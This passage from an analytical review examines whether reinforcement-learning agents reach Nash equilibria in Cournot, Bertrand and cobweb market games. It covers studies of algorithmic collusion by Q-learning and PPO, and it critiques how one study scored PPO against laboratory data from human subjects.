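| Market | Slope ratio | Steady-state price | Average price | Variance, periods 1–25 | Variance, periods 26–50 | Average earnings (points) |
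|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −0.87 | 5.57 | 5.60–5.69 | 0.34–0.50 | 0.29–0.32 | 55,193 |
| Unstable | −1.96 | 5.73 | 5.76–5.95 | 0.67–1.03 | 0.26–0.60 | 49,575 |
| Strongly unstable | −7.75 | 5.91 | 5.78–6.07 | 1.44–6.58 | 0.66–3.32 | 29,840 |

Under rational expectations the variance would be 0.25 in every market, and a participant would earn 61,242 points.

In 17 of the 18 markets, Hommes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average price and the steady-state price, and over the last 25 periods they found none in any market. The participants reached this level on average without knowing anything about supply or demand.

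Over the full 50 periods, price variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 in the stable markets, from 0.46 to 0.80 in the unstable ones and from 1.56 to 4.23 in the strongly unstable ones. The second half is a better test of rational expectations, because people need time to learn. In that half, prices were significantly more volatile than rational expectations predicts in five of the six unstable groups and all six strongly unstable groups, but in none of the stable groups.

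The stable groups did even better than the official comparison suggests. A perfect forecaster earns 61,242 points rather than the maximum of 65,000 only because of the random shocks. This shortfall implies that the shocks actually drawn had an average square of about 0.29, slightly above the intended 0.25. The stable markets had variances between 0.29 and 0.32 in the second half, so they had almost no volatility beyond the noise the experimenters added.

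The swings in the unstable markets were large but nearly impossible to forecast. Naive forecasting would have produced a regular zigzag that any attentive person could exploit, but Hommes and colleagues found hardly any patterns of this kind. Only one of the strongly unstable groups had a clear zigzag. Because the participants were not missing an easy profit, Hommes and colleagues call them boundedly rational rather than irrational. Clearly too few of them forecast with the average of all past prices, which would have calmed the market. Moving their forecasts a fifth of the way towards the latest price each time would have left a visible zigzag but earned them more, about 37,950 points each in the strongly unstable version.

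A market can swing widely even when nobody's forecast is very bad, in large part because the market amplifies small errors. Suppose five people forecast the steady state and the sixth is too high by 0.5. If the price doesn't move, the sixth person loses 65 of the 1,300 points on offer in a period, or 5%, which is about as small a loss as that from choosing 15 in the Cournot duopoly. This one forecast lowers the price by about 0.07 in the stable market. In the strongly unstable market it lowers the price by about 0.57, which is more than a typical random shock. All six people then see a surprising price, and each may interpret it differently. Small disagreements that die out in the stable market therefore keep prices moving in the strongly unstable one. The swings shrank over time in most of the strongly unstable groups, but only one group came near to settling, with its variance falling from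 3.33 in the first half to 0.66 in the second.

Evans and Ganesh use only the strongly unstable version, where people were furthest from rational expectations. With the stable version, they would have found rational expectations almost correct after 25 periods, and a learning agent that went straight to the steady state would have looked like a good model of people.

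## What learning algorithms do when they play each other

Learning agents are not guaranteed to reach equilibrium, so a trained agent's play may not match it. Whether they reach it depends on the game and on how they learn. Simulations without human subjects can show this, and for some Cournot markets there is also a proof.

### A proof for Cournot markets

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) studies firms that learn by policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. A policy gradient agent estimates which small change in its policy would raise its expected reward, then makes that change.

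Each firm's learning algorithm adjusts a single number, the firm's average quantity. In every round the firm produces that average plus random noise (or nothing, if the sum is negative), then shifts the average in the direction that raises expected profit. The firm observes only its own reward, so it can't react to what its rivals did last round.

The theorem requires the price to fall at a constant or increasing rate as total output grows, until it reaches zero. Each firm's cost must rise with its output, also at a constant or increasing rate. The noise must average zero and have a single-peaked distribution that covers all values, such as a bell curve. If every firm learns this way, the averages converge exponentially fast to the only Nash equilibrium from any starting point, provided that the price is a linear function of output or there are only two firms.

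Fouraker and Siegel's market shows why. The slope of a firm's profit there, 2.4 − 0.08q − 0.04R, falls by 0.08 for each extra unit of its own output and by 0.04 for each extra unit of a rival's. These effects form a matrix, with a row and a column for each firm, that has −0.08 on the diagonal and −0.04 everywhere else. A 1965 theorem by Rosen guarantees convergence when the sum of such a matrix and its transpose is negative definite, as it is here. This condition roughly means that the firms' combined adjustments always point back towards the equilibrium. If three firms all produce the same quantity, the gap to the equilibrium of 15 closes at a rate of 0.16 times its size, and any difference between two firms closes at 0.04 times its size. For two firms and a curved price, Shi and Zhang use another argument, which relies on a firm's own output affecting its slope more than its rival's output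 does.

There is a simpler way to see the same thing. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that Cournot markets with linear prices are potential games, in which one formula tracks every firm's incentives at once. For the duopoly the formula is

2.4 × (q₁ + q₂) − 0.04 × (q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂).

When either firm changes its output, this expression changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. Any change in output that raises a firm's own profit therefore raises the expression too. The expression has only one peak, 48, where each firm produces 20. At the collusive output of 15 each, it is 45. Bichler and colleagues add that few other economic games have this property, and that little is known about which price-setting games guarantee convergence.

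The theorem describes learning in very small steps. It doesn't cover firms that jump straight to their best replies. In a triopoly, such firms can alternate between 10 and 20 forever.

One step of the proof also needs more justification. Shi and Zhang ignore the kinks in profit where a firm's output or the price reaches zero, because the noise almost never lands exactly on one. But a kink still affects average profit when the noise lands on both sides of it. For example, the function |x| is straight everywhere except at one point, but its average under noise curves upwards. Near the equilibrium, modest noise doesn't reach the kinks, so the argument holds there. The claim of convergence from every starting point rests more on their simulations, which converged in all six test games, including two that the theorem doesn't cover.

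Fouraker and Siegel's market meets the economic assumptions, apart from the one about rising costs, which the argument doesn't really need (five of the six test games have no costs either). PPO with a neural network breaks most of the assumptions about the learner:

- A PPO agent has 25 separate probabilities instead of one average with noise of a fixed shape around it. They can pile up at 15 and 25 with little in between.
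- It estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of rounds, so every step contains sampling error, and the clip and the entropy bonus change the step further.
- Its quantities stop at 8 and 32.
- It can observe earlier rounds.

The last of these probably matters most, because an agent that observes earlier rounds can learn to produce 15 for as long as its rival does, whereas Shi and Zhang's firms cannot represent that rule.

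Two results suggest that the difference is real. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises a theoretical paper by Possnig (2023) on actor-critic learners, which, like PPO, train a policy and a value function together. In a repeated Cournot game, these learners converge to a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they observe more than the last period's price. In a student paper, *Strategies and Equilibria on Selected Markets*, Labarthe (2024) trained agents with another neural-network policy gradient method. The agents reached the Nash equilibrium in every market structure tested except the Cournot oligopoly with well-tuned settings, where they could collude.

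### Q-learning and prices above the equilibrium

Most of the evidence that learning agents miss the equilibrium comes from tabular Q-learning, an older algorithm that stores an estimated value for every pair of situation and action. After each round it updates one entry of its table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one round later. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes explores by picking one at random. As *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) notes, the proof that this works covers only a single learner.

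Waltman and Kaymak (2008) put Q-learning firms into a Cournot market and found that they tended to produce less than in the Nash equilibrium. Some of these firms had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been punishing each other.

This can happen in Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly between two Q-learning firms with no memory and a discount factor of zero. While the firms choose at random, each produces 20 on average, and no quantity earns a firm more than 16 on average. Suppose that chance then keeps both firms at 15 long enough for each to store a value near 18 for that quantity. Their other stored values still date from the random phase and are 16 or less, so 15 now has the highest value for both firms. Producing 22 against a rival producing 15 would earn 20.24, but the stored value for 22 is 15.84. With a learning rate of 0.15, a firm would have to try 22 five times, with its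 rival staying at 15, before that value rose above 18. If the firms have almost stopped exploring by then, neither will learn that 22 earns more.

Later Cournot simulations gave mixed results. Taywade, Harrison and Bagh (2022), in *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, based their simulations on Waltman and Kaymak's, with learners that only keep a running average of the profit from each quantity. With few firms and few quantities, these learners colluded to varying degrees, but usually not fully. Taywade and colleagues also describe a study by Xu (2020) with the same set-up, except that firms could choose any quantity on a continuous scale. Xu's firms converged to the Nash equilibrium.

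Calvano and co-authors (2020) ran what became the best-known experiment of this kind. It used a Bertrand market, where firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy. Demand was logit, so a firm that charged more than its rival lost some of its customers but not all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Each firm chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The Nash price for a single round is 1.473, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.925. Each firm observes both prices from the previous round, so there are 225 possible situations. The learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, and exploration fades to zero. In the original experiment, a session ended once neither firm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

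Prices settled well above the Nash level, and profits ended about 85% of the way from the Nash level to the joint maximum. Calvano and co-authors then forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and afterwards both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme, which would mean that the algorithms had learned to collude.

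Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and got the same pattern. The average price ended 67% of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price. Firms choosing at random from these 15 prices would average about 50%, because the grid is centred halfway between the two benchmarks. After one firm was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices took 4.7 rounds on average to recover. They then switched learning off, examined the finished tables, and found several things that don't fit a punishment scheme.

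A forced price increase set off the same response. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price after the other firm raised its own to the joint-profit level, which is odd if the cut was punishment. The price cuts also failed to deter deviation. The single-round cut that Calvano and co-authors tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation against the rival's final strategy raised profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one firm could gain by deviating. When firms from separate training runs played each other, prices dropped from 67% to 13% of the way to the joint-profit price. Each firm had learned to coordinate with its training partner and did not carry a collusive strategy into a new market.

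All of this supports the view that these firms charge high prices partly because they never properly tried the alternatives. Bichler and colleagues cite a study by Abada and co-authors (2024) in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. Asker and co-authors (2022) let short-sighted agents update their estimates for every price after each round, not just for the price they had charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. In the Cournot example above, that change would correct the entry for 22 within a few rounds without the firm producing 22.

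Exploration can't be the whole explanation. Taywade and colleagues tried several exploration rates in their Cournot markets, and the final outcomes barely changed. Correlation between the firms' experiments may matter too. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes related work on simpler pricing rules, in which firms that experiment independently converge to Nash prices, while firms whose experiments are correlated can end up with higher ones.

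### PPO in two kinds of pricing game

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with PPO and with DQN (deep Q-networks), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network and trains it on random samples of stored experience. Two copies of the same algorithm played each other in three Bertrand duopolies. In the standard version, all customers buy from the cheaper firm. The second version also limits each firm's sales to 0.6 units. The third is Calvano and co-authors' logit market. Each firm chose among 15 prices and saw both firms' past prices. PPO and DQN trained for 100,000 rounds and Q-learning for a million, with 20 runs each. The table gives approximate profits over the last 10,000 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the joint maximum.

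| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Capacity limit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Logit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

PPO and DQN look much more competitive than Q-learning, and because of the price grid, even some of their higher scores are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. In the standard and capacity-limited markets, the Nash benchmark is a price of zero, which assumes that firms can charge any amount. Here the available prices were about 0.071 apart. If both firms charge 0.071 in the standard market, neither can gain by undercutting, because the next price down is zero. Those prices are therefore a Nash equilibrium on this grid, with a score of 0.27. With the capacity limit, both charging 0.143 is also an equilibrium, since a firm that undercuts can sell only 0.6 units, and it scores 0.49. So PPO's 0.34 needn't involve any collusion. The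 Q-learning score of 0.5 would be ambiguous for the same reason, except that the Q-learners' prices clustered near the joint-profit price. The logit market gives the cleanest comparison, and there the gap between Q-learning and the other two algorithms is wide.

Deng and colleagues also trained PPO against a Q-learner whose table was fixed after training. In the logit market, the Q-learner kept charging about 1.75. PPO settled around 1.6 and mostly earned more than the joint-profit benchmark, while the Q-learner's profits fell to around the Nash level. Because PPO could exploit it so easily, the Q-learner's high price was not an equilibrium strategy.

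Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learning locks in high prices because it updates after every round, so a run of similar rounds reinforces itself. In their account, DQN breaks up such runs by sampling past rounds at random, and PPO slows the lock-in by limiting the size of each update. They also cite Shi and Zhang's theorem as a reason for PPO to approach the Nash equilibrium, though the theorem covers firms that set quantities and have no memory. These explanations are plausible, but Deng and colleagues did not test them by changing one feature at a time.

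PPO behaved quite differently in the market that Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) modelled on airline tickets in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*. Two firms each have 8,800 units to sell over 20 periods, after which unsold units are worthless. Demand follows the same logit formula with the same parameters, and firms again choose among 15 prices. The stock limit raises the Nash price from 1.471 to 1.693, because a firm gains less from undercutting when it can't serve all the extra customers. The joint-profit price is still 1.925. Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of PPO agents for 1,000 episodes of 20 periods, and 100 pairs of DQN agents for 50,000 episodes. The agents in a pair did not share a network.

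Textbook theory rules out collusion here. Neither firm can be punished after the last period, so both should compete in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to keep prices high in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. PPO agents first converged on competitive prices while both were still exploring heavily, but their prices rose together as exploration faded. Over the last tenth of training they reached 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is full collusion, compared with 0.23 for DQN.

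The PPO agents did not appear to sustain collusion with strong punishment. They opened each episode at high prices, gradually undercut each other and were back at a collusive level by the end. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price, both soon returned to high prices. A firm that had charged the joint-profit price throughout would sell about 365 units a period and have around 1,500 spare at the end, so it could profitably undercut its rival in the last period with no risk of retaliation. DQN agents learned to defect towards the end, but the PPO agents did not, so they had not learned the best policy against their rival and their collusion was not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

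### What decides the outcome

Deng and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues used the same demand formula and networks of the same size, yet PPO ended near the Nash equilibrium in one logit market and nearly halfway to full collusion in the other. The stock limit probably doesn't explain the difference, since Friedrich and colleagues found that tighter stocks made agents more competitive. The training set-up and the length of the game are more likely explanations.

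**Exploration.** Friedrich and colleagues reduced PPO's entropy bonus from 0.03 to 0.0001 during training, so that each agent eventually faced a predictable rival. Deng and colleagues say that their PPO agents kept exploring. An agent with a noisy rival can do little more than learn the best reply to the rival's average behaviour, which pushes it towards the equilibrium. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by training PPO on many parallel copies of the market, each with different random draws. The agents then moved to competitive prices and stayed there. Engineers usually choose the number of copies to speed up training, and few economists would think of it as an assumption about firms.

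**Learning rate and reuse of data.** Very low learning rates made PPO and DQN more competitive in the airline market, though moderate changes had little effect. Making more passes over each batch of data made PPO more collusive, perhaps because the agent then fits its policy more closely to a particular opponent. When Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learners different learning rates, the faster learner charged less and earned more.

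**Memory.** In Deng and colleagues' logit market, Q-learners that observed both firms' past prices kept prices above the Nash level whether they remembered one, two or three rounds, although prices fell as memory grew. Q-learners that observed only their own last one or two prices ended with prices near the Nash level. This change hardly affected PPO and DQN. In the airline market, hiding the rival's stock lowered PPO's score only from 0.43 to 0.41, and hiding the current period lowered it to 0.36.

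The threat of punishment only deters an agent that values future profits. In Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly, a firm that cheats on a collusive partner earns 20.24 cents in that round instead of 18. If the partner then returns to the Nash quantity for good, the cheating firm earns 16 in every later round. Cheating is unprofitable only if the discount factor is at least (20.24 − 18)/(20.24 − 16), or about 0.53. With three firms, the threshold is 0.57. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero treats every round as a separate game, so it has no reason to learn this strategy, however many past rounds it remembers. It could still get stuck at the collusive quantity of 15 by accident, as in the earlier Q-learning example.

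**Episode length.** Longer episodes led to more collusion for both PPO and DQN in the airline market, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the extra opportunities to punish. This explanation fits DQN better than PPO, which seemed to punish little. An experimenter who trains agents on a Cournot game must choose whether an episode lasts one round, 25 rounds as in the laboratory, or thousands, and each choice gives the agents a different problem.

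In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of a learning algorithm's settings as a game. Two designers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, and the two Q-learners then play a winner-takes-all pricing game for 40,000 rounds. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairs of settings, 40 times each. Only one pair was a Nash equilibrium, with both designers choosing a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices in that equilibrium were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that at least one designer would have wanted to change.

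This is a good argument against assuming by default that algorithms in a competitive market will behave like strongly collusive Q-learners. It is less clear whether it applies to algorithms that firms train in advance, because the designers in this game lose profit from every exploratory mistake. There is also no particular reason to expect a setting that is optimal for a profit-seeking designer to match the behavior of a student with a profit table.

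The opponent an algorithm faces also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports a tournament among seven standard learning algorithms in a winner-takes-all market, with each pairing playing for ten million rounds. Most pairings, including PPO against itself, ended in the competitive region. PPO against an algorithm that best-responds to the rival's recent prices ended 46% of the way from marginal cost to the price ceiling, even though each was competitive against itself. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payoff is still uncertain, stayed at 93% on the same scale.

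A "MARL prediction" for a market is the prediction of one algorithm, with one set of settings, against one kind of opponent. The case for expecting Nash play is strongest in a linear Cournot game with memoryless agents that update in small steps, and it weakens as agents gain memory, patience and a predictable opponent. A single PPO run doesn't represent learning agents in general. If it differs from the human data, the researcher should first check whether the difference persists with other discount factors, exploration schedules and random seeds.

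## PPO against the laboratory data

Evans and Ganesh trained PPO agents on all three market games and compared the agents' choices with the students' choices and with the equilibrium. They concluded that PPO gets close to the equilibrium and predicts people about as badly as the equilibrium does. The first conclusion is probably right. PPO also predicts people badly on their measure, but that measure heavily penalises any agent that settles on one action. In the Cournot duopoly, a firm that picked its quantity at random would have scored much better than PPO.

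### How the test worked

The PPO agents used a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 500 iterations. Evans and Ganesh used RLlib, a standard reinforcement learning library, and left every other setting at its default. They plot the training curves and judge that the agents had ample time to converge. They report only one configuration, so we don't know whether a different discount factor or exploration schedule would have changed the result. Such changes did affect the results in other researchers' pricing games.

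PPO and the equilibrium each predict a distribution of behaviour. In the supply-chain and Cournot games, this is the share of choices at each order or quantity. In the cobweb game, it is the distribution of market prices, not of individual forecasts. Evans and Ganesh compared each predicted distribution with the human one by 5×2 cross-validation. They split the human data in half, fitted on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this for five different splits, which gave ten scores per model.

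Evans and Ganesh use cross-validation to guard against overfitting when they calibrate the two parameters of their modified agent. The equilibrium and PPO do not use the human data, so they cannot overfit it, and their ten scores mostly reflect how much one half of the data differs from the other. PPO's standard deviations match the equilibrium's in every game, so either one trained policy was scored on every split or the training runs came out nearly identical. The standard deviations are at most 0.004, but they are weak evidence of how a new group of students would behave. If the splits divided decisions rather than people, the same students appeared in both halves.

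The table gives the average errors, where lower is better.

| Game | Equilibrium prediction | Equilibrium error | PPO error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Order 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cournot, two firms | Produce 20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Cournot, three firms | Produce 15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Cobweb | Price of 5.91 plus noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Evans and Ganesh also rank the models within each game, from 1 for the lowest error to 3 for the highest, giving each of the two Cournot games half weight. The equilibrium and PPO tie with an average rank of 2.5, and the modified agent ranks first in every game. They take the tie as a sign that PPO approximated the equilibrium well.

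### What the error measures

The measure, taken from *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023), is the sum over all actions of the squared difference between the share of people who chose the action and the share the model predicted. They set out five properties that a sensible measure should have, and of the seven common measures they examine, only this one has them all. Measures based on likelihood give an infinite error to any model that puts zero probability on something even one person did, so every pure Nash prediction would score equally badly.

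Evans and Ganesh report the square root of the error, and they seem to average over the possible actions before taking the root. The published duopoly figure of 0.16 fits this reading. The equilibrium puts 100% on a quantity of 20, which people chose in about 20% of decisions, so the gap there is 0.8. The other 24 quantities have zero probability in equilibrium and share the remaining 80% of human decisions, or about 3.3% each. The squared gaps add up to about 0.64 + 0.027 = 0.667. Dividing by the 25 possible quantities gives 0.0267, whose root is 0.163. Without that division, the root would be 0.82.

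The errors of 0.16 and 0.04 fit a measure of the gap between predicted and observed shares. They don't fit a measure of the typical distance between the predicted and chosen quantities, as a fraction of the maximum of 32. On that measure, missing by five units would give about 0.16, but people's choices are too scattered for any single prediction to reach the 0.04 that the modified agent achieved.

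The supply-chain error of 0.33 can't have been calculated over the 100 separate orders that a retailer could place. The error is largest when everybody chooses one order and the model predicts a different one, which makes two gaps of 1. With 100 actions, that error would be √(2/100), or 0.14. An error of 0.33 is possible only with 18 or fewer categories, so Evans and Ganesh must have grouped the orders. Ten groups of ten would fit the published figure well.

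Cobweb prices are continuous, so they also need to be grouped into ranges, and the width of the ranges largely determines the error. Rational expectations predicts a variance of 0.25, while a variance of 2.5 is typical of the student markets. The error between two bell curves with these variances, both centred on 5.91, is 0.016 if the ranges are 0.1 units wide and 0.13 if they are one unit wide. d'Eon and colleagues developed their argument for finite sets of choices and note that parts of it are not well motivated for continuous outcomes.

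Evans and Ganesh rank the models within each game, which avoids misleading comparisons of errors across games. The cobweb game has the smallest errors in the table, yet the students in it were very far from the theory. The table therefore does not show that rational expectations fits cobweb prices sixteen times better than the Nash equilibrium fits supply-chain orders.

### Near misses count for nothing

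The measure treats the 25 Cournot quantities as unrelated labels. If a model always predicts one quantity, its error depends only on how often people chose exactly that quantity and how concentrated human choices were overall. If people produced 21 in 5% of decisions, a model that always predicted 21 would have an error of about 0.20, although producing 21 against a rival producing 20 earns only 0.04 cents less than the best possible profit. A model that always predicted 32 would have the same error if people chose 32 as often as 21.

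Spreading the prediction over several quantities lowers the error, even when the quantities are implausible. A firm that chose 8 or 32, the two extremes, with equal probability would have an error of at most 0.15. This is lower than the equilibrium's error because the squares of two gaps of 0.5 add up to less than the square of one gap of 1.

The rounding in the students' profit table makes this more awkward, because the table showed the same profit for every quantity from 18 to 22 against a rival producing 20. By that table, an agent that chose among these quantities at random would be as rational as one that always produced 20, but its error would be about 0.07 (if people chose each of the four neighbours of 20 about 5% of the time), compared with 0.16 for always producing 20.

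Some of the same researchers have since raised this objection to a related formula, the one usually used to measure how far an agent's policy has moved from its starting habits. In *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) point out that this formula doesn't account for how near actions are to each other, and they propose the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest amount of movement that turns one spread of choices into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. If everybody produced 20, a prediction of 21 would be 1 unit away and a prediction of 32 would be 12 units away. They didn't rescore the market games with this distance, but it could be done.

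Another weakness of the error as evidence about PPO is that two models can be equally far from the human data and very different from each other. Equal errors for PPO and the equilibrium therefore don't show that PPO reached the equilibrium. Testing that requires comparing the two directly. Rawat makes this kind of comparison for simple Q-learners without memory in a smaller Cournot duopoly, with quantities from 0 to 9 and an equilibrium of 3 each. The learners' average quantity ended at 2.95, 0.05 from the equilibrium. This distance does distinguish near misses from large ones, but the exercise includes no human data.

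### Where PPO ended up

Evans and Ganesh state that PPO learned the Nash equilibrium of ordering 100 in the supply-chain game, so we don't need to infer anything from the error. The students mostly ordered between 60 and 80.

At the start of training, both PPO retailers order more or less at random between 1 and 100. The best reply to such a rival is already about 97, and once the rival orders more than 80, the best reply is the maximum. From the first batch, PPO therefore has an incentive to raise its orders, and it can reach high orders without the step-by-step reasoning that a student needs.

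The agents may also have had a stronger incentive than the students to place large orders, because Evans and Ganesh's printed formula splits the stock proportionally even when it isn't scarce. Under that formula, a retailer facing a random rival gains about 11 points a round, out of a possible 250, by ordering 97 instead of 60. Under the laboratory rule, it gains only about 3. Both rules eventually lead to orders of 100, but a learner has much less reason to get there quickly under the laboratory rule.

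PPO's order is a poor prediction of what the students order, but it is a good order to play against them because it is close to the one that earns the most, on average, against rivals who order 60 to 80.

In the Cournot duopoly, PPO's error was 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the equilibrium. Always producing 20, the most common human choice, is the best possible single-quantity prediction. PPO had a lower error than that, so the trained policy must still have varied its output. If it mostly produced 20 and distributed its other choices as people did, it produced 20 about five times out of six. On the same assumption, its error of 0.15 in the triopoly means that it produced 15 more than nine times out of ten.

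I don't think the lower error is evidence that PPO learned anything about human behaviour, because leftover randomness in its policy is enough to produce it. People chose something other than the equilibrium quantity in about 80% of their decisions, compared with perhaps 5% to 20% for PPO.

The equilibrium correctly predicts the students' most common choice, which was 20 with two firms and 15 with three, though the error barely reflects this. The number of firms is the only rule that differs between the two Cournot datasets, so this is the closest the study comes to testing whether the theory predicts how play responds to a change. The test is fairly weak. Both numbers are round, so students may have chosen them for that reason, and in the fully informed triopolies the median total late in play was 58, or about 19 each, which is hardly a response to the third firm.

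In the cobweb market, the equilibrium's error is 0.02 and PPO's is 0.03. Both figures are rounded to two decimal places, so the true gap could be anything from almost zero to 0.02. Evans and Ganesh report that the average human price often agrees with both models, but that human prices are much more spread out. A forecaster who always predicts the steady state earns about 1,230 of the 1,300 points in a typical round, whereas the students in these markets earned about 600.

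PPO may have done slightly worse than rational expectations because Evans and Ganesh gave all their agents discrete actions, so each forecast had to come from a fixed list. The supply curve in this version of the game is so steep that if all six agents rounded the steady-state forecast of 5.91 up to 6, they would supply 6 units in total and the price would drop to 5.2. A finer list would largely avoid this, but we don't know how fine theirs was, so this explanation is a guess.

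### What a random chooser would score

The comparison lacks a simple baseline. d'Eon and colleagues mention uniform random prediction as a reasonable one for a behavioural model, and it is easy to calculate for the duopoly.

In the duopoly, a firm that picks at random among the 25 quantities, with equal probability, has an error between 0.03 and 0.04, against 0.13 for PPO and 0.16 for the equilibrium. The modified agent's published error is 0.04. The random firm produces each quantity 4% of the time, while people chose a quantity of 20 about 20% of the time, a gap of 0.16. If people spread their other choices evenly, the remaining gaps are less than 0.01 each. The squared gaps add up to about 0.027, and dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives 0.033. People's other choices were uneven, with spikes at 15 and 25, which raises the error. But it can't rise above about 0.04, because choices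 that uneven would also have pushed the equilibrium's error above the published 0.16. The same reasoning gives about the same range for the triopoly.

This would happen to almost any theory that predicts a single action. With 25 possible actions, such a theory beats the random chooser only if people pick exactly that action more than 52% of the time. That is a very high standard for a game where missing by five units costs one cent.

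Before training, a PPO agent's probabilities are roughly even, so it is close to the random chooser, and its error in predicting students would have been under 0.04. Over 500 iterations of training, it got better at the game, but its error rose to 0.13.

d'Eon and colleagues recommend a scale called completeness for comparing classes of models, which gives 0% to a baseline and 100% to the best achievable prediction. PPO's squared error in the duopoly is between about ten and seventeen times the random chooser's. With the random chooser as the baseline, PPO's completeness would be far below zero, and the equilibrium's would be lower still.

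In the pooled duopoly data, random choice apparently fits people's behavior at least as well as the equilibrium does, even on a measure that credits near misses. On one such measure, the Wasserstein distance, the error of the equilibrium prediction (always producing 20) is the average number of units by which people missed 20. A firm choosing at random misses 20 by 6.24 units on average. If people's choices were roughly symmetric around 20 and less scattered than random ones, the random firm's distance from them is 6.24 minus their average miss, so random choice fits better if people missed 20 by more than 3.12 units on average. The equilibrium's published error of 0.16 implies that they missed by at least 3.2, because a tighter cluster around 20 would have produced a larger error.

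For the supply chain, whether PPO fits the data better than a random chooser depends on how many students ordered close to 100. If the orders are divided into ten groups and one in ten fell in the top group, the random chooser's error is about 0.14, less than half of PPO's 0.33.

The cobweb result is the strangest. Suppose six forecasters in the steep version of the market each pick a random number between 0 and 10 every period. Each then supplies close to 0 or close to 2 units most of the time, with an average of 0.8, so the average price is (13.8 − 4.8)/1.5 = 6.0. The variance of the price is about 2.5, including the noise the experimenters added, and each price is unrelated to the last. These prices would be hard to tell apart from those in the student markets that Hommes and colleagues ran with this supply curve, because the averages and variances are similar and neither set of prices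 has a pattern to exploit.

Yet the students did not forecast at random, since they earned 29,840 points over the 50 periods and random forecasters would earn roughly 14,000. Their forecasts were often close to the price, but a market this unstable turns modest errors into large swings. The difference between the students and random forecasters is therefore obvious in individual forecasts but not in the spread of prices. A good match to that spread is weak evidence that a model forecasts the way people do, and a bad match is weak evidence about how sensible its individual forecasts are.

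### Which people, and when

The histogram of the human Cournot data also combines students who could see their rivals' profits with students who couldn't. It pools all the rounds too, although the students began close to random play and moved away from it. Gates and Westcott regard the informed pairs' first choices as consistent with randomness, before the pairs drifted into the stable zones. In the first round, the informed triopolies produced 0.74 times as many outcomes outside the zones as random choices would, and over all 25 rounds the ratio was 0.24.

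A fairer comparison for a trained agent would use only the last few rounds. Gates and Westcott see outcomes clearly concentrated at and near 20 each late in the uninformed duopolies. If more than 52% of those late choices were exactly 20, the equilibrium would beat the random chooser, even on a measure that gives no credit for near misses. PPO might then look like a reasonable model of an experienced duopolist who can't see the rival's profit. Fouraker and Siegel's 1963 book prints the players' individual choices, so readers can calculate this share.

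The supply-chain data probably have the same problem. The retailers that Chen and colleagues studied became more rational with repetition, so their orders in the last ten rounds may have been closer to PPO's 100 than the pooled peak is.

In the cobweb game, the choice of market matters more than the choice of rounds. The parameters in Evans and Ganesh's paper match only the strongly unstable market. With prices grouped into bins 0.1 units wide, rational expectations would have an error of about 0.002 against the late prices in the stable market and 0.016 in the strongly unstable one.

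The students played between 25 and 50 rounds, while PPO had 500 batches of simulated play, which would be 50,000 rounds even if each batch held only 100. PPO's 20 may be a poor prediction even of where people would end up with enough practice, because most pairs in the 1,200-round experiment by Friedman, Huck and their co-authors ended up close to full collusion.

The agents also had more information than the students about the results of each possible choice. Students in the cobweb experiment did not know that the forecasts moved the price. The agent isn't given this information either, but its training covers the consequences of every possible forecast over thousands of simulated rounds, which no student saw in 50 periods. Similarly, a student in the Cournot experiment who never tried a quantity of 17 had to learn about it from a table of rounded profits, whereas PPO's early random play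 covers all 25 quantities many times.

### No change of rules

Evans and Ganesh tested each model on held-out data from the same game with the same parameters. Economists mostly want a behavioural model to predict what happens when a rule changes, and testing on a held-out half of the same experiment doesn't show whether a model can do that.

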